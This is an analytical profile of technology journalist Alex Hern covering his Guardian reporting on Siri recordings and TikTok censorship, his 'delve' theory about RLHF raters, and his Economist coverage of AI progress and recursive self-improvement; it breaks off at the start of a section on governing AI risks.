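# Alex Hern: his career and his journalism on technology and AI, from the Guardian to The Economist

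## Career: from political blogging to The Economist

Alex Hern is a British journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for The Economist, a London weekly. Before that he spent 11 years covering technology for the Guardian, where he became UK technology editor and wrote a weekly newsletter called TechScape. He has written repeatedly about what technology companies hide from their users, how fast AI is improving, and whether governments can control its dangers. His Guardian articles carried his byline, but The Economist prints nearly all its articles without one, so his views since the move are harder to establish.

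### Blogs, the New Statesman and the Guardian

Hern wrote about politics and economics before he covered technology. In 2021 he told Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers, that in "the early 10s" people could still blog for a living. He started at Left Foot Forward, a left-wing political blog. The New Statesman, a left-leaning weekly magazine, then hired him to run its economics blog. He gave no exact dates for either job. *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing* (Roush, 2024) also describes him as a former economics reporter who worked for the New Statesman before the Guardian.

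Hern joined the Guardian in September 2013, on the day Apple's iPhone 5S went on sale. The paper had spent that summer publishing documents about mass surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency. In a short, jokey questionnaire, Newsworks later asked Hern to name the best scoop, his own or anyone else's, and he chose that one. He said the leak destroyed trust between the state and the technology industry just before the industry's great boom, and that the world would look wildly different without it. That is a large claim, and the format gave him no room to argue for it. It fits his view, also given there, that journalism matters because without it the powerful decide what everyone else knows.

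According to Roush, Hern's subjects at the Guardian included malware on mobile phones, privacy in social media apps, cyber security, virtual reality, changes to search engines and AI. For most of his years there, AI was one subject among many.

It is unclear when he became UK technology editor, but he held the title by 2021, when TechScape launched. SXSW London, a technology and culture festival that lists him as a speaker, gives the title and the 11 years but doesn't date the promotion, and neither does Roush.

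While at the Guardian, Hern won Technology Journalist of the Year at the 2020 Press Awards, which honoured work that national newspapers had published in 2019. The judges, quoted in the Society of Editors' *Congratulations to the winners of the Press Awards*, said his entries "taken together" showed why newspapers need specialists who can "shine a light on the conflicts of big tech and privacy". Hern told Newsworks that the entries included his reporting on Apple's Siri voice assistant and on TikTok's moderation rules. The judges highly commended Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times for another privacy story, which revealed the use of facial recognition around King's Cross in London. The organisers postponed the awards dinner because of Covid-19, then cancelled it and announced the results without a ceremony. Hern called the award the highlight of his career so far, and complained that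 the dinner was the first event he had lost to the pandemic.

### TechScape

In 2021 the Guardian launched TechScape, a weekly email newsletter that Hern wrote until he left the paper. He called it the Guardian's flagship technology newsletter. The form suited someone who had begun as a blogger, because he could write in the first person under his own name and spend an edition on an argument that would not have fitted in a news story.

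Hern told Newsworks that starting the TechScape newsletter was "back to my roots", because newsletters had come close to what blogging might have become if social media had not killed it. The comparison is fair. Around 2010, readers returned to a blog for one writer's voice, but they lost the habit once Facebook and Twitter began choosing what they saw. An email newsletter goes straight to the people who asked for it. TechScape is also useful to anyone interested in Hern's opinions, because it is the longest run of argument he has published under his own name and covers the period when ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, turned AI from a specialist topic into front-page news.

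Roush reported Hern's departure on 3 September 2024. In his last newsletter, Hern told readers he would take six weeks off before starting his next job.

### The AI beat at The Economist

Six weeks from early September puts Hern's arrival at The Economist no earlier than about mid-October 2024. He had started by May 2025, when his Bluesky profile described him as "AI writer at the Economist". Neither that profile nor his SXSW London biography gives a more precise date.

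SXSW London describes Hern's job as covering the science and technology of artificial intelligence. Much of the coverage relies on three terms. A large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks.

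The first of these terms has a much firmer meaning than the other two. On 4 September 2024, the day after Roush reported that Hern was leaving the Guardian, his future colleagues at The Economist released *AGI, part one* (2024), a podcast episode on what AGI means. They noted that many of the biggest technology companies call AGI their ultimate goal, and asked how useful the idea is for understanding how AI is progressing. A week later, introducing *AGI, part two* (2024), they called it "a slippery concept". This affects forecasts, because two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree about the technology or may only be using the word differently.

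Hern covers much more than laboratory research. He has discussed government testing of AI models, interviewed company bosses about their strategies and talked to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about regulation. He does much of this on air, in three programmes.

### Babbage, The Intelligence and Inside Tech

Babbage is The Economist's science and technology podcast, published every Wednesday and named after Charles Babbage, the 19th-century computing pioneer. Its regular presenter is Alok Jha, the paper's science and technology editor. Hern usually appears as the in-house specialist, explaining a subject alongside outside experts while Jha asks the questions. In an episode on 11 March 2026 about the risk of an AI catastrophe, he appeared with Adam Beaumont and Jade Leung, the director and the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that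 tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Another episode covered "world models", systems meant to give AI the grasp of physical reality that language models lack. Its outside guests included Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI.

In the middle of 2026 Hern's role seems to have changed for a while. The Economist listed him among the "guests and hosts" of Babbage episodes on red-light therapy, a new drug for narcolepsy, low-energy cooling and quantum computers, none of them an obvious assignment for an AI writer. He was most likely presenting. In all eight episodes from 11 March to The Economist's *Why runners are getting faster* (2026) on 29 April, Jha is listed last, usually as "host". In the four summer episodes Jha is missing and Hern is listed last. Each of the four also lists another Economist journalist first, such as Tim Cross, the senior science writer, on quantum computers,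 so the episode already had a specialist. Jha is last again in two episodes from the same months that feature both men, on the robotaxi company Wayve and the French AI company Mistral.

This is not proof, because the summer lists do not mark anyone as host. But the pattern is consistent, and it extends to an episode on Hern's subject, The Economist's *OpenAI's alarming escape*, which again lists him last and lists his colleague Nikita Ostrovsky first. Whether he was a guest or the host matters to anyone who wants to quote him. A guest on Babbage gives his own view of the evidence, while a presenter reads introductions that a production team may have helped to write and asks questions that may not reflect his own concerns, so a worried question from Hern in one of these episodes is weak evidence that he is worried.

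The Intelligence is The Economist's daily news podcast. Each episode covers several unrelated stories, with a correspondent talking one of the presenters through each. *I, robot?*, from 21 August 2026, has a typical mix of stories, with Jha on whether machines could be conscious, a report on sexually transmitted infections in Europe, and an obituary. Rosie Blau and Jason Palmer co-host. Hern contributes to the programme on AI stories. Each segment has time for one clear judgement and some of the reasons for it, whereas Babbage can spend 40 minutes on a subject.

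Hern appears on camera in Inside Tech, part of Insider, a set of long video programmes for subscribers that The Economist launched on 9 October 2025. InPublishing's *The Economist announces The Economist Insider* names him and Tom Standage, the paper's deputy editor, as the technology programme's presenters. By September 2026, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Economist video strategy*, it was one of four monthly programmes in a weekly rotation, with the others covering economics, geopolitics and defence. Hern uses it for long interviews with the heads of AI companies. One was with Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who is betting on smaller models that customers can adapt, while most of his larger rivals race towards superintelligence. Hern and Jha then weighed up Mensch's case in an episode of Babbage based on the interview.

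The Economist had commercial reasons for putting its writers on screen. Tani (2026) reported in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* that the median age of its subscribers had risen from 51 to 61 since 2015, and that it had spent millions of pounds on Insider to make its anonymous staff recognisable. As a result, a larger share of Hern's work carries his name than his job at a newspaper with unsigned articles would suggest.

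### Unsigned articles, and what can be credited to Hern

In an account of its editorial practices that was on its website in 2021, The Economist explained why it omits writers' names. The main reason it gave was its belief that what is written matters more than who writes it. The custom began as a way to make a small staff look large. James Wilson, the founding editor, wrote almost all of the first few issues in 1843 and called himself "we". Anonymity now lets many writers speak with one voice. The staff debate each week's leaders, the articles that state the paper's opinion, in meetings open to every editorial employee. Journalists often work on articles together, and editors rewrite some of them heavily, so the result is often what the paper calls the work of a "hive mind".

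The Economist makes some exceptions to its practice of anonymity. A special report, a collection of articles on a single topic, normally carries its author's name once, at the start, and a retiring editor signs a farewell. The Economist also identifies its journalists in audio and video. Liv Moloney, its head of video, explained why in Digiday's *The Economist launches new audio and video tier targeting younger subscribers*: "You simply cannot do video with a set of anonymous people." She also said that the work remains collective.

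Hern, The Economist's AI writer, may often write its unsigned articles about AI, but Ostrovsky, Standage and Jha cover the subject too, and editors can change the argument of even a first draft by Hern. The paper also has firm politics. It describes its outlook as classical liberalism, has campaigned for free trade since its foundation, and states that its articles combine news with "The Economist's perspective". An article that supports or opposes a new AI law may therefore reflect that tradition more than its writer's beliefs. Hern's past doesn't help to separate the two, because although he made his name at publications to the left of The Economist, a job on a left-wing blog in the early 2010s is poor evidence of his views on AI policy in 2026.

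The work that can safely be attributed to Hern is limited to articles and newsletters he signed, most of them at the Guardian, opinions he has given on air as himself, and reporting that The Economist credits to him by name. Babbage's producers, for example, direct listeners to "Alex's exclusive conversation with Demis Hassabis", which establishes that he did the interview and chose at least some of the questions. But the opinions in it are Hassabis's, and any editorial that draws on it expresses the paper's view.

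Hern posts on Bluesky under his own name, but his posts from May 2025 add little about his career. They are mostly about the Channel Tunnel, board games, London housing and how to play a music CD in a PlayStation halfway through a game. Several others are reposts, which show what caught his eye but not necessarily what he agrees with.

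## What technology companies conceal: Siri, TikTok and the workers behind AI

Much of Hern's reporting at the Guardian was about what the owners of a technology did with it, and the technology itself was often ordinary. Two of his award-winning stories, both from 2019, concerned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and TikTok, an app for sharing short videos. Users could not tell that strangers were listening to some Siri recordings, or that TikTok's moderators had orders to hide certain subjects.

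Hern had warned of such cases when he told Newsworks that, without journalism, the powerful shape even "our very understanding of the truth". The Snowden leak was a similar disclosure. It revealed in 2013 that intelligence agencies were collecting data in bulk from familiar phone networks and email services. Hern's claim that the leak destroyed trust between the state and the industry is partly true but overstated. In 2016 Apple went to court rather than help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, but American technology companies went on selling cloud computing to the CIA.

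### The Siri recordings

In July 2019 Hern reported that contractors working for Apple regularly heard private conversations recorded by Siri, the company's voice assistant. His source was a whistleblower who asked not to be named. Apple was sending the contractors a sample of recordings, which they graded on whether the user had meant to activate Siri, whether Siri had recognised the request correctly and whether its answer was suitable.

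The most sensitive recordings came from accidental activations. Siri is supposed to activate when someone says "Hey Siri", but according to VentureBeat, the sound of a zip, the word "Syria" or raising an Apple Watch at a certain angle could also trigger it. An accidental recording could last up to 30 seconds. The whistleblower, quoted in iMore's *Accidental Siri recordings may reveal your private information*, had come across "private discussions between doctors and patients", business deals, apparent crimes and people having sex. The recordings came with data showing the user's location, contact details and apps.

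Amazon and Google had already admitted that people listened to recordings from their assistants. Apple had told customers that it used Siri data to help the assistant "understand you better", but Hern pointed out, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Contractors Also Listen to Some Siri Audio Without Users' Explicit Knowledge*, that it did not explicitly say humans listened to the recordings. Apple replied that it analysed only a small portion of requests, did not link them to a user's Apple ID and had the work done in secure facilities. Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) noted that the share was under 1% of daily activations and that many clips lasted only a few seconds. This answers part of the complaint, but a recording with no Apple ID attached can still identify a patient if her doctor says her name aloud.

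Apple suspended the grading about a week after the report, according to Consumer Reports (2019). Apple apologised on 28 August. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), the company conceded that "we haven't been fully living up to our high ideals", and said that people had reviewed under 0.2% of requests. It promised to stop keeping audio by default, to use recordings only from customers who opted in, and to let only its own employees hear them. Those employees would try to delete anything Siri had recorded by accident.

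Another former contractor gave a milder account. IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings* reports that the contractor told the Irish Examiner most clips were simple commands and personal details came up occasionally. The contractor also said graders had to get through more than 1,000 recordings a shift. The two accounts are compatible, because if only one clip in 500 contained a private conversation, each grader would still hear about two a shift.

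Hern later summed up the story for Newsworks as "Apple spying on users of Siri", which goes further than the evidence. Spying implies that Apple set out to overhear people, but the whistleblower described accidental recordings that Apple kept and passed to strangers without clearly telling anyone. Apple apologised for the practice, which also led to a long lawsuit.

American users sued Apple in 2019, and their allegations relied mainly on the Guardian article, according to Midpage's summary of *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2021). In September 2021 a federal judge, Jeffrey White, let nearly all of the case go ahead (Stempel, 2021). By then the plaintiffs were making allegations that Hern had not, including one man's claim that he had received adverts for a brand-name surgical treatment after discussing it privately with his doctor. Apple denies using recordings in that way, and said in *Our longstanding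 privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) that it has never built marketing profiles from Siri data.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle the case, Associated Press' *Apple agrees to pay $95 million to settle lawsuit alleging Siri eavesdrops* (2025) reported, so no trial decided the point. White approved the deal in September 2025. His order, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), covers Americans whose private conversations Apple obtained through accidental activations between September 2014 and December 2024. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reported that Apple also agreed to delete individual recordings from before October 2019. Claimants received about $8 a device, up to about $40 each, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. Apple makes $95 million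 in profit in less than half a day, so the publicity probably harmed it more than the settlement did.

In February 2025 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights group, filed a complaint that used testimony from Thomas le Bonniec, who had started checking Siri transcripts in May 2019. He writes that he heard people talk about their cancer, their dead relatives and their drug use when they had not meant to wake Siri. AppleInsider describes him as the whistleblower who set off the scrutiny of Apple. That October the Paris prosecutor's office announced it had referred the matter to the cybercrime police, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025). Apple pointed to its January statement and declined to comment further.

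### TikTok's moderation rules

In September 2019, two months after the Siri story, the Guardian published Hern's report on leaked rules for moderators at TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The rules covered subjects that the Chinese government wants kept quiet, including Tibetan independence, the banned religious group Falun Gong, and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which the army crushed.

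Moderators mainly dealt with forbidden videos by deleting them as outright violations or marking them "visible to self", which left them visible only to the person who had posted them (BBC, 2019). Robitzki, in *Forbidden Tibet Memes*, added that mentioning Falun Gong could get a user thrown off the app, while TikTok's algorithm pushed other posts so far down that very few people would see them. The quieter penalties are more troubling because a user whose video gets no views will probably assume that it was dull, whereas one whose video disappears knows that a moderator has removed it and can complain.

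ByteDance replied that the guidelines the Guardian had seen were old and that it had since phased them out, but it did not claim they were fake. The leak is good evidence of what TikTok once told its moderators to do, but much weaker evidence of what it did after 2019. It also doesn't show who wanted the rules. A Chinese company might write such rules to stay out of trouble without any official asking it to, though Robitzki took the documents as proof that China was willing and able to use the app for its own ends.

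Later disclosures make ByteDance's reply to Hern less reassuring. In 2020 The Intercept obtained more TikTok rules, including instructions for moderators to suppress videos of users who looked unattractive, disabled or poor. Josh Gartner, a TikTok spokesman, gave much the same answer, saying that most of the livestreaming rules were no longer in use or had never been in place, but he wouldn't say which. *TikTok and WeChat*, a policy brief from the same year, found that TikTok, which by then had nearly 700 million users, was still censoring or demoting posts on several political and social topics, including Xinjiang and gay and transgender issues.

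American politicians were already worried about TikTok's Chinese ownership. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The court relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data, so it did not settle whether TikTok censors what they see.

### "Delve" and the workers who rate AI

Hern also wrote about the hidden workers behind AI. TechScape for 16 April 2024 was about "cheap, outsourced labour in Africa" and its effect on the English that chatbots write. It followed an online row that began when Paul Graham, an American investor, posted that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians answered that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed.

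Hern's explanation depends on how companies finish training a large language model. Once the model can predict text, workers write examples of good answers for it to imitate. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers compare several answers to the same question and pick the best, and the company trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. If the workers even slightly prefer a word, the model may learn to use it constantly.

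AI companies often hire these workers in African countries, where many people speak excellent English and wages are low. Hern wrote that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or America, and that the workers' language had produced a system that "writes slightly like an African". In the passage that later researchers quote, he was referring to the examples the workers wrote. Willison (2024) called the explanation "a pretty solid theory" when he summarised the column on his blog, but he emphasised the workers' votes instead.

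The theory makes two claims, which have received different levels of support. The first is that human feedback gives chatbots their odd vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. They then used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model to measure how predictable ChatGPT's abstracts were. With the raw version, these were about as predictable as human abstracts. With the version that had gone through later training, they were much more predictable, scoring 0.886 against 1.051 for human abstracts on a measure of surprise, where lower scores mean more predictable text. This suggests that something in the later training contributes to the vocabulary, though the test can't separate the effect of the workers' examples from that of their votes.

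Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then tested whether people prefer the words that chatbots overuse. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, 90% of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after the researchers excluded careless participants, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. The preference is small, but the researchers argue that training can turn small preferences into strong habits. They had removed "delve" and 20 other notorious words because an earlier experiment suggested that people had grown suspicious of "delve". The result therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't test Hern's own example.

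The evidence for Hern's other claim, that the word came from African English, is weaker. In 2024 Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any one variety. But most of its national samples contain only about a million words, too few to say much about a rare word. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a much bigger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, with Nigeria and Ghana further down. This counts against treating "delve" as distinctively African. But Hern had compared Nigerian business English with British and American usage, and Nigeria's lower rank in online news doesn't settle that comparison.

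The 2025 experiment can't settle the matter either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or America. Juzek and Ward suggest that the raters' youth might explain their preference. Another possibility is that tired people skimming unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality, wherever they live. Outsiders find it hard to choose between these explanations because AI companies keep the details of how they train their models secret, including who does the rating.

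Ugwuanyi also objects to Hern's tone. Hern called it "the final indignity" that if AI sounds like African English, then African English sounds like AI. Ugwuanyi takes this to mean that Hern thinks it undesirable for a machine to sound African. That seems unfair. The more natural reading is that people did badly paid work to train the machine, and now readers would mistake their own writing for its output, which is what the Nigerians who answered Graham complained about.

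The word "delve" is already becoming less common. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found it in 0.5% of papers in 2022, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) dates the decline of such words to April 2024, the month of Graham's post and Hern's column, and suggests that writers began to avoid them once they had a bad reputation. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) finds it plausible that newer models stopped producing them.

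Concerns about the workers behind AI have persisted. 404 Media reported on a meeting of African workers who train AI and are now organising. One speaker, Angela, compared their position to life under the Imperial British East Africa Company. "We are just products, part of their operation," she said.

### The Horizon scandal

Hern comes closest to stating his general view in his column on the Post Office scandal, where he argues that a scandal about faulty software is not really a technology story. The software, Horizon, was an accounting system built by Fujitsu that British post offices began using in 1999. It reported cash shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches.

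The Post Office's behaviour supports Hern's argument. All large programs have bugs, and an organisation that admits this can correct its accounts. Public Law Project, a legal charity, notes that the Post Office treated Horizon as infallible even though its own investigators accepted that it had flaws. According to Prospect, executives kept telling ministers, Parliament and the press that the system was "robust".

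The New World puts more of the blame on technical ignorance. It argues that the ministers and officials responsible for the Post Office lacked the skills to question what IT consultants told them, and that a civil service of generalists did not expect them to have those skills. This helps to explain why nobody in government raised the alarm sooner, but it hardly excuses the Post Office's own executives, who rejected the findings of a detailed report on Horizon's problems, commissioned as doubts grew after 2014.

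## How far and how fast AI is advancing

Hern wrote about GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, in the first issue of TechScape in 2021. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share their work, had built it with OpenAI. Programming went on to become the first profession that AI changed thoroughly, but in 2021 Copilot could only finish a line or write a short routine. The programmer still decided what the program should do and checked that it worked.

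OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Hern's Guardian report a few days later opened with a warning that professors, programmers and journalists could all be out of a job within a few years. Academics said the chatbot had written exam answers that would have earned an undergraduate full marks. All three professions still exist four years later, so the warning was premature, but Hern was right to worry about jobs.

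### What the last newsletter predicted

In his final TechScape, in September 2024, Hern answered questions about where technology was heading. He doubted the dates given by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has long predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with them by 2045.

That was a reasonable doubt at the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later its successor managed 12-hour tasks. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that the company's Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. These are mostly software tasks, and a model is credited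 with a given length if it succeeds only half the time. Even so, 2029 is much easier to defend than it was when Hern wrote. The 2045 date also depends on brains and biology, about which coding tests provide very little evidence.

Hern also noticed that futurists now expect superintelligence to come before mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind onto a computer, and to work out how uploading could be done. They once imagined uploading as a step towards superintelligence, and nothing since 2024 has revived that view. The order matters because an uploaded person would already have human memories and values, whereas a language model has only what it gets from training.

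He praised machine transcription and translation, which save a reporter hours. He was less impressed by Google and Meta. He thought their established businesses were no longer at the exciting frontier, though AI might bring them back to it. AI has done that for Google, whose models now compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has had a harder time, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for years, has left to start AMI Labs, which is building a rival kind of AI.

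### Who will pay for the last 5%?

Hern discussed AI for about an hour in *The ultimate A.I. explainer*, an episode of the British politics podcast *Oh God, What Now?* released on 5 August 2025. The presenters, Andrew Harrison and Zoë Grünewald, wanted to know how far off AGI was, which jobs it would destroy, and what would happen if "the promised turbo-growth of 30% a year" arrived. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with more than 20 years at 3%. The phrase comes from the programme's notes and does not show that Hern expected such growth.

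A listener summarised Hern's answers in *The ultimate AI explainer*, a thread on a forum for Mac users, so the arguments below are paraphrased. Hern argued that investors put so much money into models with obvious faults because they are betting that the models will become good enough to train their own replacements, which would then fix the faults. A company could repeat the process several times a day, with results nobody can foresee.

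This account of investors' motives has held up well. A year later, Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, described companies raising hundreds of millions to build AI that improves itself. The claimed speed is more doubtful, because training a leading model takes weeks or months on a vast number of chips, and a cleverer programmer, whether human or AI, can't simply skip that. Several rounds a day would require small changes to an existing model or a way of training new ones with far less computing power.

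Hern's second argument was about jobs, including his own. Even if a good enough AI could do 95% of what a journalist spends time on, he argued, the real value might lie in the other 5%, when a person realises that a throwaway comment matters and asks the question that gets the scoop. But he questioned whether anyone would pay a full salary for that 5%.

An employer might keep paying a journalist whose routine work is done by AI, if the journalist could fill the freed time with more of the valuable work. One reporter would then do the work that used to need 20, and would be well worth the salary. But there would have to be 20 times as many scoops to find, and readers who want them all. If either runs out, the employer will keep one reporter and dismiss the rest. The valuable work is also hard to separate from the routine. A reporter often recognises an important remark because she sat through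 the dull hour before it, and if a machine sits through that hour, she may never hear the remark. Hern's best-known stories, on Siri and TikTok, began with a whistleblower and a leak, and such sources usually want to know whom they are trusting.

AI companies have been running something like this experiment on their own programmers. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its AI model, Claude, wrote most of the code while the engineer directed and reviewed it. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic kept paying such people, but it is a fast-growing company with almost unlimited uses for more software, and few newspapers are in that position.

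Hern also pointed out on the forum that Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about apparently helpful laws of robotics causing disasters. Another member objected that in most of them a few very clever humans work out what went wrong, and often fix it. Both descriptions are fair, but Asimov's humans have time to investigate, and people might have much less time if AI were building AI.

### Recursive self-improvement, step by step

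That process, recursive self-improvement, was the subject of *What happens when AI builds itself?*, a June 2026 episode of The Economist's Babbage. Hern and Alok Jha appeared with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

The basic idea in the programme's notes is that model A builds a better model B, which builds an even better model C, with no humans to slow things down. At present, a laboratory's staff choose an idea to try, write the code, test it in small experiments, judge the results and then use a great deal of computing power to train a new model. AI can take over these jobs one at a time. Once it does them all, model A can produce model B by itself. Model B is better at the same jobs, so model C should arrive sooner or be a bigger improvement.

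Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much time each round saves. Suppose model B takes 12 months to build and every later model takes half as long as the one before. The rounds last 12, six, three, then one and a half months, and however many follow, the total never exceeds 24 months. But if training can't take less than three months, whoever runs it, the rounds stop shrinking and progress is fast but steady. Progress would also be steady if improvements became harder to find at the same rate as the models got better at finding them. So people who agree about how clever the models are can still disagree about what happens next, depending on whether they think progress is limited by a shortage of good ideas or of chips.

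According to the notes, the process might be "just a couple of years away". They attribute this forecast to neither Hern nor Tegmark, so it is the programme's own. The notes link to an unsigned Economist article from 7 June 2026, *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, which reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had written more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025.

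### How much research AI already does

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research, and its evidence is strongest on tasks where the goal is set for the model. It gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The result is convincing because it is timed and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

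In a second experiment, the company gave Claude more freedom. It asked a team of Claude agents to work out how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, a standard problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

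Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The company deliberately picked moments when the staff went wrong, and another copy of Claude did the marking, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the staff. The rise of 13 points in five months is more informative than the 64%.

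Anthropic also had a commercial reason to impress people, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it was fairly frank about the weaknesses of its figures. It called the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When it polled 130 of its researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic thought a little optimistic. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but this figure also needs caution because a copy of Claude again decided what counted as success.

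Others in the field disagree about what to call this. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026, quoted OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems, while many observers stressed that writing code at an engineer's request is far from running the research. According to the article, Anthropic itself thought AI would most likely keep speeding up the engineering while humans kept control of the research.

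A laboratory that had already closed the loop should be pulling away from the others. Evans (2026), a technology business newsletter, reported in July that the top few laboratories overtake each other every month or two and that none can keep a lead. This suggests that no laboratory has closed the loop, although we would see the same pattern if all of them were speeding up together.

### LeCun's objection

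LeCun, who was a guest with Hern on The Economist's *Can “world models” fix AI’s blind spots?* in February 2026, thinks the industry is improving the wrong kind of machine, one that doesn't understand the physical world. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that today's models are useful and have a market, but will not lead to human-level intelligence. In April he called this view controversial, because the industry has staked hundreds of billions on the opposite (Brown University, 2026).

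LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts the result of an action. Given the current state of a room and a proposed movement of a robot's arm, for example, it would predict the room's next state. The robot could then plan by trying many movements in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result came closest to its goal. LeCun would train such systems on images, video, sound and scientific data. Ponce explains in *Are World Models set to transform AI?* that LeCun's version works with an abstract summary of the scene, so it doesn't have to predict every detail. A robot about to knock over a cup needs to predict that the cup will fall, but not how light will play on the spilt tea.

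Language models may already contain something of the kind. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in creating modern AI, told Jha in The Economist's *Geoffrey Hinton* that artificial neural networks can think, reason and understand the world. However, Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that language models seem to learn "bags of heuristics", scores of separate rules of thumb that work in particular situations but do not form a consistent picture and may contradict each other. Such a system can do well for a long time and then fail badly when something unfamiliar happens.

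LeCun could be right about the physical world and still be wrong about the pace of progress. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so a model with a poor sense of how cups fall can still make training code run 52 times faster. His objection applies more strongly to AGI in the full sense and to useful robots than to recursive self-improvement. If AI does learn to run its own research, it might also discover what language models are missing, and the dead end wouldn't delay progress for long. One of LeCun's fellow guests was Shlomi Fruchter, a research director at Google DeepMind, which builds both world models and language models.

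### Mensch's bet

Arthur Mensch, the boss of Mistral, prefers smaller, adaptable models to the race for superintelligence. According to the notes to The Economist's programme on his interview with Hern, he also argues that models should be open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and that companies should build and serve AI closer to its users. A bank or an aircraft maker with its own copy of a model does not have to worry that a supplier in California will raise the price or withdraw the service.

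Mensch has become less dismissive of powerful AI. In April 2024 he called other bosses' fascination with it "very religious" and said that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). He has since accepted that AI can be more intelligent than humans in many fields, "including in research", in remarks collected in *Arthur Mensch*, a profile on a site that transcribes interviews with executives. He still rejects the singularity, the idea of runaway progress beyond human understanding, because it assumes that nothing will cause friction. This objection is similar to the argument about the three-month training run and is stronger than his earlier appeal to atheism.

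There is some market evidence in his favour. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July 2026 that demand for open-weight models was soaring and that their makers were close behind the leaders. *Open vs. closed models*, a note from the Swiss asset manager Vontobel, cites an academic estimate that closed models still handle roughly 80% of the world's AI usage, but adds that open ones have overtaken them on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. Developers who compare prices are moving towards open models like Mensch's, while most ordinary users stay with the big chatbots.

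But Chinese companies lead that market, so he may be right about open models and Mistral may still gain little. Investors are hopeful about the company, which raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It is also still competing to build the most capable models. In October, according to Fortune, Mistral claimed that its new Large 4 had "frontier" performance among open models in coding and cyber defence.

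## Whether AI's dangers can be governed

Hern was reporting on the dangers of language models almost four years before ChatGPT. In *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release*, Hern (2019) told Guardian readers on 14 February that OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory backed by Elon Musk, was withholding the full version of GPT-2. Fears about AI have since grown from fake news to human extinction, and the proposed remedies now include an international pause rather than just delaying a model's release.

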